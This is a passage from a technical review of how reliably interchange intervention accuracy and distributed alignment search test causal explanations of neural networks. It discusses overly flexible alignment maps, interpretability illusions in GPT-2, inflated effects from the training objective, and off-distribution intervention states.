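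However, high scores within a group can also be uninformative. For the language spoken in a city, an alignment in Llama 3.1 8B had an overall IIA of 14.3%, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping between two English-speaking cities isn't supposed to change the answer, so a swap that does nothing would score just as well. The researchers rightly count this case as a failure of the alignment, which separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general. The Gemma result is better evidence because moving between positions in the list does change the answer.

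### Which site and variable to test

A variable close to the output is easy to swap successfully but tells us little about the steps before it, and the trivial model is an extreme case of this problem. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) compares two variables on indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads something like "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier analyzed how GPT-2 small does this task using attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. According to their analysis, some heads suppress the repeated name, and later heads copy the remaining name to the output.

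Senthil Kumar tested this account on three versions of GPT-2. The first was the unmodified network. The second kept the original weights but left only a selected set of connections active, typically 256. The third was a network he had trained further so that about 58 connections were enough for the task.

| Where the swap takes place | Further trained, 58 connections | Original weights, 256 connections | Unmodified GPT-2 |
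| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name-copying heads, next to the output | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Name-suppressing heads, one step earlier | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |

The three networks have different scores in the second row, but a tester who looked only at the first row would conclude that the account fits all of them almost perfectly. Easy pairs can't explain these scores, because swaps at randomly chosen connections succeeded at most 4% of the time. In the unmodified network, other connections probably carry enough information past the swap to preserve the original answer in many cases.

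The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training, because the networks also differ in the number of active connections. When Senthil Kumar cut the network with the original weights down to as few connections as the further-trained one, it could no longer do the task in two of three runs. In the third run it scored 0.845, compared with 0.965 for the further-trained network.

The score also depends on the size of the swapped part. In the first layer of Geiger and colleagues' 16-neuron equality network, IIA for the two equalities rose from 0.88 to 0.97 to 1.00 as the intervention size grew from 1 to 2 to 8. Any such rise may come partly from the network and partly from the extra freedom a larger subspace gives the search.

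### Which maps to allow

The tester has the most freedom in choosing the alignment map, which DAS fits to the causal model's answers. To check whether this fitting could raise IIA by itself, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, whose accuracy on the equality task was 50%. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input.

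They took this as confirmation that DAS can't construct new behaviour out of random structure, only search through the structure that is there. This is more reassuring for small networks than for large ones, because a rotation of n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 adjustable angles. That is 120 for a layer of 16 neurons and about 1.3 million for a layer of 1,600, so the search has much more freedom in a wide random layer.

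A rotation is still a fairly restricted map, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any network can then be aligned perfectly with any algorithm that solves the task, given five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
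- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own place.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

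The earlier addition example shows roughly why the theorem holds. Because every input has its own state, an invertible map can rewrite each state as two labels that both identify the input. One label goes in the coordinates assigned to S1 = X + Y, and the other goes in the rest. Swapping S1 from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) then produces a mixed pair of labels. No ordinary input produces this pair, so the map can translate it back into any unused state, including one that makes the network output 12. The same method works for every other pair of inputs. When the base and the source are the same input, the labels match and the network gives its usual answer, so it must already solve the task.

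A map like this is a giant lookup table that contains the algorithm's answer to every swap. The network only has to read out the answer the map selects, so IIA is 100% whatever the network does internally. Sutter and colleagues call their construction a form of extreme overfitting.

### Aligning networks that can't do the task

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be found. To test whether training finds one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with an invertible neural network whose size they could vary.

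With rotations, IIA for the equalities showed its familiar sharp drop in the later layers of a trained equality network. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. So the finding that the equalities are best looked for in the first layer depends on the choice of map. On an untrained network, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs.

They also tried indirect object identification on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The causal model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. At a middle layer, the non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size, even though these models have learned nothing about language. The theorem doesn't cover them, since it assumes that the network solves the task.

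The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. Rotations came close only once the model was fully trained, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. So how complex a map must be to reach high IIA does seem to reflect something about the network, even where the IIA of the most powerful map does not.

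In practice, a flexible map doesn't make every hypothesis succeed. IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map for the hypothesis that the equality network carries the identity of the first object forward. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the non-linear map was too small to use it.

### Can limits on the map save the measure?

Sutter and colleagues describe this as a dilemma. If testers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, and there is good evidence that some concepts are stored that way. But if they allow any map, the test is uninformative. There is no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. This problem arises with the non-linear version of DAS in the BlackboxNLP competition.

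The simplest response is to use only linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues consider reasonable when there is independent reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, and in the Pythia experiments their IIA tracked the model's real ability best. But a rotation, which is a linear map, sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy in those experiments, which may mean that the rotation had partly learned the task. Geiger and colleagues' results on wide random networks also suggest that this can happen.

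A more demanding test is whether the map works on new kinds of input. Ordinary held-out pairs are not enough, since the non-linear maps scored high on those. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low, so the map had learned something specific to the training names. The rotation for Alpaca passed this kind of test when it worked on a new price range.

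Testers could also penalize complex maps. Researchers debated the same issue with probes several years ago, because a powerful probe can memorize a task that the network doesn't represent. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorize, reporting its accuracy and complexity together, or scoring it by the length of its description. Each idea could also be applied to alignment maps, but Sutter and colleagues point out that the debate about probes was never settled. Reporting IIA for a range of maps, from rotations to large networks, at least lets readers see how much the score depends on the map.

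### More than one algorithm can fit

Even if the map were limited, more than one algorithm could be correct. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Maxime Méloux and colleagues that many algorithms can be aligned with the same network. Some of the differences between these algorithms are harmless. Pîslar and colleagues note that one can always add useless steps to an algorithm without changing its answers. Other alternatives are competing accounts of the computation. For example, "(A and B) or C" always has the same value as "(A or C) and (B or C)", but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. Testing only the final answer could not distinguish them, but *Bucketing the Good Apples* did so by finding a site for "A and B".

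It is easier to test whether IIA detects wrong explanations when the right one is known. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares more than thirty measures on ten systems with accepted explanations, including a gas, a predator and prey population, a computer processor and a transformer built to run a known program. Each measure was tested on correct explanations and on deliberately broken ones. Measures based on interventions did best overall, but in six further experiments, each with a subtle planted error, IIA detected the error in only two.

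IIA missed some of the six planted errors partly because it compares only outputs and never disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. One of the errors was a hidden common cause, and another was a leak of influence from a variable that the explanation ignored. Méloux and colleagues propose Causal Abstraction Error, which can compare several variables at once and injects noise into the omitted parts to see whether anything changes. It detected all six errors. They designed both the measure and the experiments, so the test favours their measure, but IIA's failures are still real.

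Running more swaps helps detect rare errors, but not errors that the measure doesn't test for. In the transformer experiment, a wrong explanation failed only when the first item in a list was the smallest, which happens in one of every ℓ lists of length ℓ. Detecting this failure with 95% reliability took about 2.5ℓ interventions. As Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, the new measure doesn't solve the problem of overly flexible maps, because it evaluates whatever alignment the tester supplies, and a sufficiently contrived one can still pass.

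## Does a successful swap use the network's own mechanism?

Unlike an unrestricted alignment map, a rotation can't reach a perfect score by acting as a lookup table. But a swap along a single direction can still produce the predicted output by a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explained how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion.

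### A direction made of two halves

Suppose the state at a site is just two numbers, and the output is a score for how strongly the network prefers the source's answer to the base's. Let Δ be the change in the state from the base run to the source run, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the effect of a small increase in each number. Copying the whole state changes the output by w·Δ. A swap along a learned unit direction d copies only the part of the change that lies along d. It moves the state by (d·Δ)d, so its effect on the output is

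$$\mathrm{effect}(d) = (w\cdot d)\,(d\cdot\Delta)$$

This is exact if the output is linear in the state, and an approximation otherwise.

Now let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), so that switching inputs changes only the first number and the output depends only on the second. Copying the whole state doesn't change the output. Neither does a swap along the first axis, because the output doesn't depend on it, or a swap along the second, because the two runs agree there. But a swap along the diagonal, d = (0.707, 0.707), has an effect of 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5. The two runs differ by 0.707 along the diagonal, and adding that difference back along the diagonal moves the state by (0.5, 0.5). This changes the second number, which switching between these inputs never does.

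Makelov and colleagues call a direction like the first axis "causally disconnected" and one like the second "dormant". Activations vary along the diagonal because of the first axis, and changing them along it affects the output because of the second. The diagonal has the largest effect of any direction here, so training that rewards the predicted answer will find it.

Transformers have many dimensions available for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, the feed-forward block of each layer has 3,072 hidden neurons, which a weight matrix compresses to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state therefore don't affect anything downstream, but the state can still vary along them from input to input. Makelov and colleagues expect an illusory direction in almost every feed-forward block that lies between two components communicating some feature.

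### Name order in GPT-2

Their main experiment returns to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. According to Wang and colleagues, the name-suppressing heads, in layers 7 and 8, signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name-copying heads use this signal.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction that carries the name order, so that swapping it would make GPT-2 answer with the repeated name. They tried two sites at the last token. One was the hidden state of layer 8's feed-forward block, which plays no significant part in Wang and colleagues' account. The other was the residual stream after layer 8, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Besides IIA, they measured the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, in log odds. A score of 0% means no change, and a score above 100% means the preference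 reverses on average.

| What the swap copies | Reduction in preference | IIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feed-forward block, whole state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward block, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

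In the feed-forward block, swapping along the learned direction removed almost half of the preference, while copying the whole block slightly strengthened it. Most of the swap's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that provably can't reach the output. Overfitting to particular names doesn't explain this, because the test sentences used new names and templates. Even after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random matrices, they could find a direction with a stronger effect, so the effect can't be evidence of anything the block had learned.

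The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test. It was also close to the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues regard the residual-stream direction as faithful to the model's computation. They argue that the residual stream is generally a safer place to intervene, because everything earlier layers contribute at that token must pass through it.

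Makelov and colleagues also found the illusion in factual recall, using GPT-2 XL. Intervening along a learned direction in a feed-forward block could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished without the direction's disconnected part. This may explain why small edits to a layer's weights can overwrite a fact even if the layer doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such edits are roughly equivalent to interventions along one direction, so they too can work through a dormant pathway.

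### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept most of these measurements but reject the word "illusion". They object mainly that good explanations also count as illusions under the same test.

Wu and colleagues use a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. It turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, which equals x. The third neuron carries the signal, so copying it from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the output to 5. Swapping the component along the diagonal of the first two neurons also gives 5, because the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues call the third neuron faithful and the diagonal illusory. When Wu and colleagues remove the part of the third neuron's direction that doesn't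 affect the output and repeat the swap, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect is left, so the third neuron fails the test even though both groups agree that it is the correct explanation.

That figure comes from using the trimmed direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its own length, which is less than one unit. A swap along a direction normally uses a unit vector, and rescaling the trimmed direction to unit length gives the full 5. But the trimmed diagonal also gives 5, because a network with a single output number has only one direction left after trimming. The test therefore can't distinguish the two explanations in this network, which supports the broader objection better than the 20% does. Makelov and colleagues had conceded that the labels are artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer makes the diagonal take the third neuron's role. They argue that in a language model,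 such a rotation would have to mix the states of different components.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. They read an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, and they distrust the log-odds measure because it can fall by half without changing the answer, as when a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%. The warning is fair, but GPT-2's preference was much stronger, at about 33 to 1 on average. Reducing its log-odds by 46.7% would leave it at between 6 and 7 to 1, a large change even though the model would still favor the right name. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components often contribute to one signal, so three swaps of this size could together reverse the answer.

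The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. The causal model amounted to "return the source's answer", and many directions could satisfy that for one pair without generalizing to any other fact.

Both sides agree that GPT-2 keeps the name order in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of 70% there and 4% in the feed-forward block. The two sides disagree about what a dormant pathway would mean if someone showed that one exists. Wu and colleagues would consider it "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". It would show something the network can do, but it wouldn't be enough to support a claim about how the network reaches its ordinary answers, because the pathway carries nothing on ordinary inputs. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply,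 later became a co-author of the published version of the paper it criticizes.

### When a part does more than the whole

The table shows another odd result in the residual stream. The learned direction had a larger effect than the whole state, and its IIA was 20 points higher, even though the whole state includes the component along that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how this can happen in *Whose Effect Is It?*.

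Return to the two-dimensional example with Δ = (1, 0), but let w = (1, 1), so that the output depends on both numbers. Copying the whole state now has an effect of 1. So does a swap along (1, 0), the direction in which the input changes the state. The best direction lies halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5 degrees:

$$d = (0.924,\ 0.383) \qquad (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta) = 1.307 \times 0.924 = 1.207$$

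This swap moves the state by (0.854, 0.354). It loses a little of the real change in the first number but gains more by changing the second, which the input doesn't change. A swap along the perpendicular direction would have an effect of −0.207, and the two effects add up to 1.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this holds generally to first order, ignoring any curvature in how the output depends on the state. The effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Such a part does not necessarily isolate the variable any better. In the example, (1, 0) is exactly the direction of the variable, and it gives 1.

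If all pairs share the same direction of w, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole state, depends only on the angle θ between w and the average change in the state:

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole state}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

At 45 degrees this ratio is 1.207, as above. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested language models on tasks with two possible answers and found a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last state before the output, which gives a ratio of about 3.3.

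DAS tends towards the upper end of this range because its cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability of the predicted answer rises towards 1. A direction can therefore lower the loss by pushing the output further than the source input itself would.

To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS with different objectives from the same starting points, across 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The correct effect is known at the last state before the output, because copying that whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded this effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, to a squared error that targets the effect of replacing the input, the result was typically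 within about 3% of the target, so the excess must come mostly from the objective.

### The excess and IIA

In these experiments, a swap counted as a success for IIA if the model then preferred the source's answer to the base's, however strongly. At the last state before the output, the median accuracies per model were:

| Swap | Median accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| DAS with cross-entropy | 0.96 to 1.00 |
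| DAS with squared error | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| Whole-state patching | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Whole-state patching at this site reproduces the model's own accuracy on the source inputs. When DAS scores higher, some of its swaps must produce right answers that the model doesn't give on its own. DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 cases with an excess. In another 317, both scored 1, so the difference in effect size didn't show up in IIA. Using the squared error brings the effect close to the network's own in size but lowers IIA, so choosing the method with the highest IIA would favour inflated effects.

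Inside the network, the comparison is harder to interpret because copying the state at one token usually transfers only part of the input's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 sites in the six smallest models, and DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. For example, at the verb "cherished" in a film review, copying the whole layer-10 state in Qwen2.5-0.5B had 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while DAS had 86%. When they froze the attention patterns at their values in the base run, the DAS effect also fell to 9%, so the learned direction had worked mainly by making later layers attend more to the verb. Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the total excess of DAS over whole-state patching, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching itself.

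DAS changed the output at 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. A map of DAS scores could most easily mislead at these sites. Most of the effects there were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

### Comparing a swap with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a three-step check for any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Measure also how much the site adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and use the larger figure as the reference.
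2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention frozen, to see how much of its effect passes through attention. The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no training.

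The test measures the size of an effect, but whether the effect is an illusion in Makelov and colleagues' sense depends on how it arises. The illusory diagonal in the toy network would pass because its effect is exactly the same as that of the whole state. The residual-stream direction that they consider faithful would fail because its effect is larger than that of the whole state.

Whole-state patching is also a natural reference only when the causal model predicts the source's answer, as it did on all of these tasks. In the earlier addition example, copying the whole hidden state would give the source's answer, 15, instead of the 12 the causal model predicts. Whole-state patching did badly on RAVEL's Isolation tests for the same reason.

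Another option is to change the training objective. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* that the strong objectives borrowed from fine-tuning lead to overfitting and sometimes to unnatural outputs. Their method, Concept DAS (CDAS), keeps the swap but trains it to match the source run's full next-token distribution instead of making one answer as likely as possible. The loss therefore increases if the swap makes the answer more likely than it was in the source run.

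In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, CDAS worked well at the last state before the output, where its median effect was 0.91 to 1.06 times the correct one. It helped much less inside the network. CDAS still produced a significant positive effect at 3,720 of the 4,630 sites where whole-state patching did not, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy. Its target is the output for the complete source input, which a single site often doesn't determine. Minimizing squared error against the site's own whole-state effect gave results much closer to that effect.

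### States the network never reaches by itself

The swaps in the two-dimensional example also produce states that no input produces, because inputs move the state only along the first axis and the learned swap takes it off that axis. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines when this matters.

Swaps that produce states outside the network's natural range are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. If a swap takes the first coordinate from the rightmost point and the second from the topmost, the result is 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. Some swap will produce a state outside the natural range unless the natural states fill a box whose sides line up with the axes. Grant and colleagues also found such states in practice, with Boundless DAS and two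 other common kinds of intervention.

Unnatural states can be useful, like the one that exposed the weakness of the AND network. Grant and colleagues argue that whether such states are a problem depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. A shift away from natural states is harmless to claims about a network's output if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. For example, if those layers use only the sign of a quantity, a swap can change its size without changing the output. The same shift could still undermine a claim about an intermediate layer.

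The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has three hidden units. Inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, inputs of class B activate none, and the network answers A if any unit is active. A common intervention adds the average difference between the classes to a class B state to try to turn it into class A. The answer does change to A, but for one of the two class B states it changes only through the third unit, which no natural input activates, so the output matches the hypothesis without showing how the network recognizes class A.

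An unnatural state may also produce an unexpected answer only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives the expected answer, A, when a context value is below 0.75, but gives C when it is above that. Without the intervention, the network answers C only once the context value reaches 1. A tester who tried only values below 0.75 would record a success every time, and testing every possible context is infeasible.

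Grant and colleagues add a second loss to DAS to keep swapped states closer to natural ones. For each swap, they find natural inputs that give the causal model's variables the values the swap should produce, average the network's states on those inputs, and penalize the distance between this average and the swapped state. In the Alpaca price experiment, a small weight on this loss reduced the divergence from natural states without lowering IIA.

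They also tested a modified version, which covers only the directions assigned to variables, on a synthetic task with ten classes. Using it instead of the ordinary DAS loss reduced the distance between swapped and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, but IIA barely changed, from 0.997 to 0.999. Alignments trained with the new loss also transferred better to classes outside their training set. Across 30 runs, greater divergence in training was associated with lower IIA on the new classes.

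The evidence for better transfer comes only from this synthetic task, and the loss penalizes harmless and harmful divergence alike. Grant and colleagues don't claim that the loss eliminates hidden pathways. Staying close to natural states can't guarantee that, because even a small step may activate a hidden pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a DAS swap never moves the state further than copying the whole state would, yet it can have effects that the whole-state copy doesn't.
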